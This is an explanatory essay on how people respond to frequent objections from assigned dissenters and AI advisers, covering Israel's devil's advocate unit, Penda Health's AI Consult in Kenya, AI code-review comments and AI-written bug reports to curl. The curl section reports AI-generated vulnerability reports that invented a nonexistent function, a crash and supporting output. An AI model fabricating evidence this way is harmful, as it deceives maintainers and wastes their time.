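Israeli military intelligence has had an office of assigned dissenters for about fifty years. It set up the office to challenge its own assessments after failing to foresee the attack that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973. The office's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view. There is only weak evidence that people learned to ignore this routine dissenter, though its recent history looks like an obvious example.

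Before Hamas killed about 1,200 people in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, the prevailing assessment was that Israel had deterred Hamas and the group wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the head of the unit challenged this assessment four times in the preceding weeks. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He sent papers to decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He also made the argument at an annual intelligence meeting on 26 September and again the next day, in front of the head of military intelligence.

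This account rests largely on a letter that the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had good reason to stress that he had been right. Other accounts agree that the papers existed and had no effect. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* reports that senior officials ignored both.

Officials may have ignored the office partly because disagreeing was its job. Even when an officer in that role is sincere, as this one seems to have been, the people who receive his papers can't easily tell real alarm from routine disagreement. He had no way to mark an objection as unusually serious, as a judge can by reading a dissent aloud.

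But senior officers also rejected warnings from people who had not been assigned to disagree. IDA, an American defence research institute, notes that many junior analysts and border sentries raised the alarm. Lawfare describes a young non-commissioned officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and military targets. In July 2023 she told her commanders that Hamas intended to carry out a massacre in the communities near the border. The army later dismissed an intelligence colonel who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary" (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*). These warnings were apparently sincere, and some came from soldiers who were watching the border. If they failed too, the devil's advocate's assigned role can't fully explain why he failed.

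The better-supported explanation is that officials were too sure of their existing view. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning* (Roll, 2025) summarises the army's internal review, which found that belief in deterrence had kept intelligence officers from correctly interpreting the signs of an attack. Political leaders shared that belief and had built their policy on it. Roll writes that more authoritative figures decisively rejected the dissenters and that, unlike in 1973, no senior figure had spent months promoting a different view. On this account, rank mattered more than how often anyone had objected.

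The office had also become weaker. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, says that the army had reduced the office's staff and its commander's rank, and that the office had lost its relevance by October 2023. The Cipher Brief describes it as down to a handful of people. These cuts could be a sign of fatigue, since an institution might shrink an office whose objections have become tiresome, but budgets or reorganisations could also explain them. To show that routine was the cause, one would need to know how often the office had objected over the years, how often it had been right, and whether officials had paid less attention as its papers accumulated.

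Officials disregarded a correct objection from the devil's advocate office 17 years before the Hamas attack. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* describes how Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship with a missile in 2006. The ship's defences were off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such weapons, although the devil's advocate had argued that it did. The same account concludes that the office had still partly contained groupthink, so what is known of its earlier record doesn't show a simple decline.

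According to a review in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a 2023 book on the office by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza attributes the ups and downs in its influence partly to how much importance each head of military intelligence attached to it. The office's methods strained relations with the analysts whose work it criticised, who could come to see its staff as troublesome or insufficiently expert. The book recommends more dialogue, so that analysts feel the criticism is there to help them. It also finds that the office was more effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it. This resembles Hollander's idea of credit, and suggests that a standing dissenter can remain useful after years of objecting, as long as the person in charge still believes the objections are worth hearing.

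## An AI that objects to clinicians' decisions in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, and since 2024 its clinicians have had access to an AI that can check their decisions. The current version, AI Consult, covers every visit, objects often and gives a reason for each objection, so it resembles the purchasing manager's adviser more closely than any alarm does. Two large studies have measured its effect on the quality of care, and both recorded how far clinicians acted on its objections.

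Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and a supervised internship. They treat patients of every age with almost any complaint. According to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

### How AI Consult works

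Clinicians at Penda type the record of each visit into separate fields for the main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, the diagnosis and medicines. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that whenever a clinician leaves one of these fields, the system sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model's instructions include local guidelines, details of how Penda works and examples of problems at each level of severity. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

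- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, a clinician can still keep the original decision. If the clinician changes the record, the model checks it again and returns a new colour.

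In one case, a two-year-old had been vomiting and a blood test showed anaemia, but the clinician recorded only tonsillitis. After a red alert flagged the anaemia, the clinician added it to the diagnosis. Yellow alerts can matter too. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR that she thought a baby with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold until a yellow alert recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

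### The version that clinicians had to ask for

In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians got advice only if they clicked a button. Korom and colleagues say that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) used the system's logs and found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over the first eight months. The figures may differ because use kept growing after that, or because the two teams counted different kinds of visit.

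In interviews, some clinicians said they asked for advice only on complex or unclear cases. That saves time, but a clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommend looking for alternatives to advice on request. To catch mistakes that clinicians don't notice, an AI has to offer advice unprompted, but unprompted advice can become tiresome.

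Clinicians also chose a summary of at most one paragraph about four times as often as a full consultation of several paragraphs. This supports the idea that brevity reduces overload, although the summary also differed in focusing on what to do next.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked this version for a full consultation. The AI's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the visits, but in 62% the clinician changed nothing in response. Many of those clinicians had nothing to fix, since the panel found no safety concern in 63% of the original notes. But in 362 visits, about a quarter, the clinician went ahead with a potentially harmful plan even though the AI had given helpful guidance.

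Lost trust is a more likely explanation than alarm fatigue, because these clinicians had requested the advice and their use of the tool was growing. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that the AI sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya or tests that their clinics seldom did. Agweyu and colleagues suspect that such mistakes led clinicians to ignore good advice as well.

Clinicians also seemed to follow bad advice more readily than good advice. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the AI's harmful recommendations and only 22% of its beneficial ones. Much of this gap could arise simply because clinicians left their decisions unchanged. When the researchers re-examined the most serious of the harmful recommendations, most turned out to be omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Changing nothing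 would then count as following the harmful advice, but as ignoring good advice.

### Tuning the tool against alert fatigue

Penda built the current version of AI Consult to run in the background of every visit, and its staff spent months trying to keep clinicians from tiring of it. They found that the severity thresholds mattered a great deal. If the threshold for an alert was too low, testing immediately showed too many alerts, and clinicians might then start to ignore them. The thresholds are written definitions and worked examples in the model's instructions rather than numbers, so Penda adjusted them by rewriting that text.

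Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still triggered a red alert, because a clinician can't safely choose tests without them. Missing details in the patient's history were harder to handle. The model kept giving red alerts for them, and Korom and colleagues concede that these objections were not unreasonable. But acting on them all would have required Penda's clinicians to change their note-taking too much, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. It gave up some correct objections so that the rest would keep their force, which is the remedy for overload, not for the cry-wolf effect.

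Early in the rollout, the model also objected to missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). It also called for tests that the clinics didn't offer. Penda rewrote the instructions to stop these alerts.

Some of the excess alerts came from a programming mistake. When a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was typing the clinical notes, the software counted the click to acknowledge it as leaving the notes field. The model then checked the half-written notes and flagged them as incomplete with another red alert, which could start the process again. Korom and colleagues call this a "painful cycle" of clinically inappropriate pop-ups. Penda's engineers ended it by no longer counting an acknowledgment as leaving the field.

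Penda also had to get the timing right. In an early design, the model checked the record only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back. This suggests that late objections can get a weak response however rare they are. An objection raised after a purchasing manager has agreed to a deal with a supplier will probably have less effect than the same objection an hour earlier.

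The green tick was a late addition. Without it, clinicians who saw no alert would wait in case one was still coming. Showing nothing when a decision is sound should reduce habituation, but it can leave people unsure whether the AI has finished. A small tick seems a reasonable compromise, since it takes far less attention than a paragraph of approval.

### Fewer mistakes with the AI

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts but not showing them. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits by 106 clinicians, but their breakdown by group adds up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI.

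From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. By those figures, about 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and 57% had a treatment error.

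This base rate is much higher than the purchasing manager's 5%, which makes an adviser's job easier. If 57% of treatment plans are flawed, an adviser that objected at random would be right 57% of the time. The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the model's last word on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For diagnosis the figures were 46%, 35% and 21%. The colours were therefore informative but far from perfect, and for tests they had no relation to the doctors' ratings. Unreliable ratings may explain some of this weakness, because two doctors who judged the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance.

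The improvement came with longer visits, which lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without it. The difference was larger in visits where the model ran more often. Clinicians in a busier clinic might not have the extra time. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

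OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development and helped with the analysis and writing. It also selected the doctors who rated the visits, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blind rating give some protection against bias, but both organisations had an interest in a good result.

### Alerts "left in red"

To find out whether clinicians were acting on the alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final response was red for at least one part of the record. If a clinician dealt with the problem behind a red alert, the next check would probably come back yellow or green, and the visit would no longer count. Shadow mode let Penda calculate the same rate for clinicians who never saw the alerts.

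At the start, clinicians left problems in place at a rate of 35–40% whether or not they saw the red alerts, so the alerts had almost no effect. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, which ruled out the explanation that clinicians were ignoring bad advice.

The clinicians had only just received the new version, so it would be wrong to call this alarm fatigue. OpenAI says they often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were. Some may not have seen them, because the system was slow during the first month and red alerts didn't appear reliably. That month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician saw the alerts.

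Penda made the system faster and then, from March, campaigned to get clinicians to respond. Respected colleagues at each clinic served as "peer champions", who explained what the tool was good and bad at and coached others every week. In training sessions, senior staff went through real cases where a clinician had acted on a red alert and the patient had received better care. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers', which surprised many of them.

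By the end of the study, the rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the AI and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew over the same period, from 4% in February, which could have been chance, to 13% from March onwards. The campaign didn't work equally well for everyone. The best tenth of clinicians got their rate down to zero, but the rate rose again towards the end among those with the highest rates, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged.

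The left-in-red rate is a weak target because clinicians can lower it by writing whatever satisfies the model. Clinical notes did become longer in the AI group. Korom and colleagues also had two other OpenAI models rate the visits, and their ratings showed a 19–22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the human doctors' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have been learning to write for a language model. But the doctors also found real improvement, so this explains at most part of the fall.

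### Learning that makes objections rarer

Clinicians also began to avoid the mistakes that caused alerts. At the start of the study, about 45% of visits in the AI group "started red", meaning that the model's first response to at least one part of the record was red. By the end, this share had fallen to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the group that saw no alerts. The pattern was the same for treatment plans alone. Clinicians had presumably learned from earlier alerts what the model would object to, and several described AI Consult as a learning tool.

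This accounts for a good part of the drop in the left-in-red rate. At first, roughly five out of six visits that started red also ended red. If that proportion had stayed the same, the fall from 45% to 35% in visits that started red would have brought the left-in-red rate down to about 29%. It actually fell to 20%, so about half of the improvement came from clinicians causing fewer alerts and half from their resolving more of them. (These are rough figures, because a visit can also start well and turn red later.)

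An objection that comes with a reason can teach the person who receives it to make better decisions, which leaves the adviser with less to object to. If a purchasing manager is told three times that a contract needs a cap on liability, the manager may start adding one. Alarms usually can't become less frequent in this way. How often a heart monitor goes off depends on the patient's condition and the monitor's settings, whatever the nurse learns.

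As people learn from an adviser and make better decisions, a smaller share of its objections will be correct. Penda was still far from having this problem, because the doctors found many errors even in the AI group. But an adviser that teaches well may need a higher threshold for objecting after a year than it had on the first day.

### Whether clinicians were tiring of the alerts

The typical clinician with AI Consult handled 395 visits. If about 40% of them started red, that clinician saw red alerts in about 160 visits over eleven weeks, close to the purchasing manager's two hundred objections. Clinicians responded more strongly to the alerts over those weeks. This is probably the best evidence so far that people don't inevitably stop heeding an AI that objects often.

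It doesn't show that habituation was absent, however. Every clinician who saw the alerts also got the coaching, the rankings and the faster software at about the same time. Habituation could have been weakening their response while the campaign strengthened it by more. To separate the two effects, Penda would have needed another group that saw the alerts without any coaching. Eleven weeks may also have been too short for habituation to show. In an 18-month study of prescribing alerts at a Seoul hospital, doctors' override rate began to climb only after about a year.

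Only 63% of the clinicians who had the AI answered Penda's anonymous survey. All who answered said that it had improved the care they gave, but some mentioned alert fatigue, and one asked for fewer prompts. Another complained that the tool flagged injections in red even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Clinicians can recognize this kind of mistake, and if it happened often enough, it could produce a cry-wolf effect.

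Penda's success also depended on its clinicians' managers, who wanted the alerts heeded, measured whether they were, and followed up with clinicians who fell behind. Many AI advisers will lack this support. A purchasing manager might have a boss who does the same, but a company head or minister may have nobody to send them a weekly left-in-red rate.

### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a trial began to test whether AI Consult made patients better off. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in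 the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's.

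Either way, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that prevents about one treatment error in eight. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The result seems to rule out a large benefit to patients over two weeks, but a small one is still quite possible.

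The tool appeared to improve clinicians' decisions. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated a diagnosis or a treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when clinicians had the AI. Notes were also more complete, by a similar margin.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them:

| Panel's view of the AI's advice | Share of alerts | What the clinician did | Share of alerts |
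|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% | Followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% | Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Neutral | 4.0% | Did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% | | |

About 92% of the advice was therefore safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed less than a fifth of it. The panel judged only 28.4% of their responses justified. Even if every justified response was among the 805 cases where the clinician didn't fully follow the advice, 521 of those cases would still be unjustified. Unlike an override rate, this is direct evidence that good advice was wasted.

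The 92% doesn't measure the alerts' precision, because advice can be safe and appropriate without pointing to a serious flaw. For example, it might recommend recording one more detail. Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. At that rate, a clinician has to read about two recommendations to get one that helps.

Clinicians completely ignored only 23% of the red alerts, far below the override rates for ordinary prescribing alerts. The large group of alerts they partly followed is harder to interpret, because a single red alert often contains several recommendations. The alert about the anaemic two-year-old suggested revising the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering further tests and adding the anaemia to the treatment plan. A clinician who did the most important of these and skipped the rest would count as partly following the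 advice.

Some clinicians may also have had reasons that the panel didn't accept. In the earlier study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care outside Penda afterwards (8%) than patients who received only appropriate ones (12%). Korom and colleagues take this to mean that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicines they feel they need. A clinician who drops a needless antibiotic because of a red alert may therefore have to disappoint the patient. The trial found no clear change in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest the practice may be too ingrained.

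The trial and the earlier study measured clinicians' responses differently, so comparing them doesn't establish that the response faded once the campaign stopped. Fading would be consistent with the trial's lack of added incentives to use the tool, and with clinicians in the AI group spending hardly any longer on a visit than those in the control group. But following part of the advice might be enough to turn a red alert yellow, so the same behaviour could look good by the left-in-red rate and poor by the panel's standard. The trial also gives only one overall figure for how often clinicians followed the alerts, not weekly figures, so it can't show whether they gradually paid less attention.

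## AI comments on code and AI-written bug reports

Programmers receive huge numbers of AI objections, and public records show much of how they respond. On a shared project, a programmer sends each set of changes, called a pull request, to colleagues, who read the code and comment on particular lines. The programmer then revises or defends the code until the reviewers accept or reject the changes. AI tools now write many of these comments, usually with a reason, and the programmer can often ignore them.

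### How often developers act on the comments

Two large studies of GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, seem to contradict each other. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,486 comments by four AI tools with 1,166 comments by human reviewers on the same 51 projects. Language models judged whether later changes to the file had dealt with each comment. The models agreed with human judges about 91% of the time on a sample of the harder cases.

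| Reviewer | What it commented on | Comments | Led to a code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | Whole files | 2,831 | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | Whole files | 773 | 0.9% |
| ai-pr-reviewer | Specific lines | 713 | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | Specific lines | 169 | 6.5% |
| Humans | Specific lines | 1,166 | 60.0% |

About 40% of the comments from ChatGPT-CodeReview, the most widely used AI tool, gave developers nothing to act on. They only summarised the code or gave advice as vague as "test thoroughly". But this explains little of the gap between AI and human reviewers. Among comments with a specific suggestion, developers still acted on about 7% of the tool's and about 75% of the humans'.

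Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found that developers responded much more favorably. They collected 54,791 comments by AI coding agents on 342 projects. Three products made nearly all of the comments. Developers had marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. The researchers then excluded comments that an AI agent had resolved by itself, and added some that developers said they had fixed without marking them. Developers had resolved or acted on 37,512 of the resulting 53,086 comments, or 71%.

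The tools probably account for some of the difference. Those in the earlier study mostly ran on older models, and the most popular one was given only the changed code. In the later study, more than half of the comments came with a fix that the developer could apply directly. But newer tools are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Cynthia and colleagues cite another recent study, by Goldman and colleagues (2025), in which developers left 60–70% of AI comments unresolved.

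The two studies also measured different things. Sun and colleagues looked for a change in the code, whereas Cynthia and colleagues mostly relied on developers clicking a button that closes the discussion under a comment. A developer may click it after fixing the problem, after deciding that the comment is wrong, or to tidy the page. GitHub also lets a project block changes until someone has closed every discussion, which gives developers a reason to click the button regardless of what they think of the comment. The 71% is therefore closer to the share of comments that developers dealt with than to the share they accepted.

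The opposite mistake is possible too, because developers sometimes accept a comment without closing the discussion. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 still-open discussions and found that in 114 of them the developer had agreed with the AI or fixed the problem.

### What makes a comment work

Developers acted on 76% of the comments that included a ready-made fix, compared with 65% of the others. Including a fix remained the strongest predictor of whether developers acted after the researchers adjusted for length, clarity and type of explanation. The comments that developers didn't act on were longer, averaging 807 characters compared with 617, but a few very long ones account for much of that difference, as the medians were 405 and 356. Length mattered more for comments about faults in how the program works, perhaps because those take more effort to understand.

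Even with all of these features, the statistical model did only a little better than chance at predicting which comments developers would act on. Fixes may be easier to write for simple problems, so adding one to an objection about a hard problem might help less than these figures suggest.

Developers acted on about 67% of comments about faults and 74% of those about matters such as documentation, naming and structure. Renaming a variable takes seconds, whereas a fault can take hours to fix and the developer first has to be convinced that it exists, so the higher rate doesn't mean that developers cared more about naming. The purchasing manager's adviser could likewise raise its acceptance rate by objecting mostly to spelling mistakes. An acceptance rate is a poor measure of an adviser's usefulness unless we know how serious its objections were.

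When developers replied to an AI comment but didn't accept it, the most common reason was that they had written the code that way on purpose. They gave this reason in 112 of the 470 discussions and called the AI's suggestion incorrect in only 67. Experienced project members gave it in 29% of their discussions and less active members in 17%, presumably because experienced members knew more about why the code was written that way. A purchasing manager might have similar reasons for an odd contract clause, and an adviser that doesn't know them will keep objecting to the clause.

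### Comments that nobody answers

Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. Developers neither resolved nor answered the other 14,600 or so, which make up 27% of all comments. Some developers may have read the comment and fixed the code without saying so, while others may never have looked at it. The records don't show which happened.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 45% said that code authors didn't engage with AI comments at least half the time. Only 23% said the same of comments that needed a response. So respondents thought that some of the unanswered comments didn't need one.

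Only 4% of respondents said that they themselves mostly ignored AI comments on the code they were reviewing, and 89% said they had checked whether such comments were valid. They may have described their own habits too kindly. But they were answering as reviewers, whose job is to look for problems, while the code authors they described may have just wanted to get their changes accepted.

The complaints in the survey suggest several causes of the silence. Overload is one, since 53% of respondents found AI comments too long or complex at least half the time, and 39% said there were too many. Inaccurate comments, which 35% reported at least half the time, could produce a cry-wolf effect. Nitpicking, where a comment may be correct but not worth the interruption, drew complaints from 42%.

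People may also keep ignoring an AI adviser after it improves if its early versions were careless. One interviewee said that the first versions of the company's review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". Research on alarms gives some reason to expect this, but one developer's remark is weak evidence for how long the effect lasts.

Some developers now filter the AI's comments before anyone else sees them. In the survey, 46% had generated comments and posted only some, and 39% had edited comments before posting. One interviewee had let an agent post by itself until colleagues complained, and he now runs it privately and sifts through its findings. Filtering raises precision and means that a person has judged each posted comment worth making, but it takes some of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

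### Growing approval of AI-written code

The best-known evidence of habituation in code review comes from people judging an AI's work rather than receiving its objections. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests between January and July 2025. They approved 30.5% of the pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 43% in the last.

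This could reflect growing carelessness or better code. AI coding agents improved quickly over those months, and people may also have learned which tasks to give them. As with permission prompts, we can't interpret a rising approval rate without knowing how much of the work deserved approval.

The reviewers' comments don't suggest that they were getting careless. Late comments were about as long as early ones (17 or 18 words) and no less specific or constructive. However, a reviewer who approves a change without reading it usually leaves no comment, so the least careful reviews would be missing from this comparison.

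Another measure moved the opposite way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-written pull requests that projects had accepted. In mid-2025, more than half had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written code. Both findings could be true if more people were reviewing AI-written code but each was slightly more willing to approve it. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such trends can reverse depending on whether the person who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer.

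Neither finding shows whether developers get tired of AI comments on their own code. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same developers for months and compare how they treated early and late comments of similar quality. No published study seems to have done this, although much of the necessary data already exists, because GitHub records who resolved each comment. Without such a study, the large share of unanswered comments can't count as evidence of habituation, because developers may have ignored just as many in the first week.

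### Why tool builders let some faults through

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI designed the reviewer in its coding product, Codex. The designers accepted that it would miss some real faults in exchange for higher precision, because they expected developers to bypass a slow or noisy tool.

Their rule weighs the expected benefit of a comment against its costs. Let *p* be the chance that the comment is correct, *S* the cost it saves if it is, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth posting if

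*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0

which is the same as

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose that catching a bug now saves two hours later, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 20 minutes. The reviewer should then post the comment if it is at least 21% likely to be correct. If catching the bug would save only 25 minutes, the threshold rises to 67%. For a spelling mistake, where the correction would save 5 minutes, the threshold is 120%, so the comment isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be correct. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar point about a typing error in someone's private research notebook.

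The cry-wolf effect increases *F*. A false alarm wastes the time needed to check it, which *V* already covers, but it can also lead the developer to skip a later, correct comment. If that raises *F* from 20 minutes to an hour, the threshold for the two-hour bug rises from 21% to 39%. The reviewer should then hold back a comment that is 30% likely to be correct, even though it would be worth checking if it were the only comment the developer received. *F* is hard to estimate because nobody has measured how much one mistaken comment reduces attention to the next.

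OpenAI applies the opposite policy when it uses automated checks to train models that write code. It prioritizes catching as many mistakes as possible and accepts an oversensitive checker. This makes sense if the main reason for holding back is to protect a person's attention, because repeated false alarms don't make a training program ignore later ones.

Giving an AI reviewer more information can reduce both missed faults and false alarms. When OpenAI let its reviewer read the whole program and run it, instead of showing it only the changed lines, the reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Changing only the threshold for objecting reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

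At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. A code change is a stricter measure than a closed discussion, and the rate is far above those Sun and colleagues found for older tools. But it doesn't prove that precision kept the comments credible, because OpenAI makes the product and didn't test a noisier version on some of its developers to see whether they stopped reading. In the open-source projects, Codex had the lowest share of resolved comments of the three agents. That isn't necessarily a failure, because nearly all its resolved comments concerned functional faults, while many of Copilot's concerned documentation and style.

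A selective reviewer has another drawback. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. With a higher threshold for commenting, the reviewer will more often stay silent about faults it had some reason to suspect, so its silence should reassure people less. The purchasing manager would need to know this about an adviser that rarely objects.

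### The flood of poor reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. A small team maintains it, led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg. For years the project paid a bounty to people who reported security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit.

Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) describes what happened once AI could write these reports. In the first half of 2025, the project received about two a week. About 20% were what he called "AI slop", and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe a real vulnerability. In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he analysed a typical example that attributed the problem to a function that didn't exist. The AI had also made up the crash and the technical output that was supposed to prove it.

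The flood got worse in late 2025, and on 26 January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of the bounty in a message titled *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*. The project also moved its bug reporting from the HackerOne platform to GitHub. That was a mistake, according to *curl security moves again* (2026), and reporting returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without the bounty.

The poor reports did so much damage because of what a report used to prove. Before AI, a detailed account of a vulnerability took hours or days of skilled work. Few people would do that work unless they had good reason to think they had found something, so a careful report was evidence in itself. (This made it a costly signal.)

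Suppose the bounty is $1,000 and a report takes $200 worth of work. For someone who only wants the money, a report is worth sending if the flaw is at least 20% likely to be real. If an AI can write the report for $1, a 0.1% chance is enough. People will then send reports they hardly believe, and a smaller share of reports will describe real flaws, even if the program has as many real flaws as before. Maintainers also can't separate good reports from bad ones by their style, because an AI can make both look equally thorough.

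How much a bug report should raise a maintainer's belief in a flaw depends on how much more likely the report is to arrive when the flaw is real than when it isn't. Suppose the maintainer would put the odds of the flaw at 1 to 20 before reading the report. If the report is 20 times as likely to arrive when the flaw exists, the odds become even. If AI makes the report equally likely either way, the odds stay at 1 to 20, but the maintainer still has to check the code, which Stenberg says can take from hours to days.

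Ending the bounty removes the financial reason to submit speculative reports, though some people will still send poor ones in the hope of credit for a discovery.

### How accuracy restored their value

Within weeks of the return to HackerOne, the reports were much better, though almost all of them still involved AI. Stenberg wrote in April in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that described a confirmed vulnerability had risen to 15–16%, at or slightly above its 2024 level, and many more of the rest described real bugs that weren't security risks.

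Better AI probably contributed more to the improvement than the end of curl's bounty did. Stenberg asked on social media whether other open-source projects had seen the same trend, and people from more than 25 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, said yes. The poll was informal, but curl's decision can't explain an improvement at all these projects.

The reports became worth reading again while remaining easy to write. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg notes that they now often include a good reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. Producing one used to be complicated, and now it takes "just a prompt or two". But a reproducer works only if the flaw exists, and a maintainer can run it to check, so a false report is much harder to pass off as true.

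An AI adviser could benefit from the same difference. Its objections will always take little effort to produce, so a purchasing manager can't infer much from an objection alone. The manager can learn more from the adviser's record, or from evidence that would be hard to produce if the objection were mistaken, such as the exact clause and a calculation of what it would cost. But many objections can't be tested so cleanly. For example, the manager can't run a program to find out whether a supplier will go bankrupt.

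### Too many correct reports

Better reports didn't make the maintainers' work easier. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg's account from May, when curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If about 15% of these were still genuine, each week the project was getting roughly one real vulnerability and six reports that weren't vulnerabilities. In early 2025, the genuine share was a third of that, but the project received only about two reports a week that weren't vulnerabilities.

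Each report also took longer to handle. Maintainers could sometimes quickly dismiss a report about an invented function, but for a real bug they have to work out whether an attacker could use it. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. The curl project now asks people, in its disclosure policy, to explain the issue briefly in their own words. The problem here was almost entirely overload, since the maintainers believed most of the reports and still couldn't keep up.

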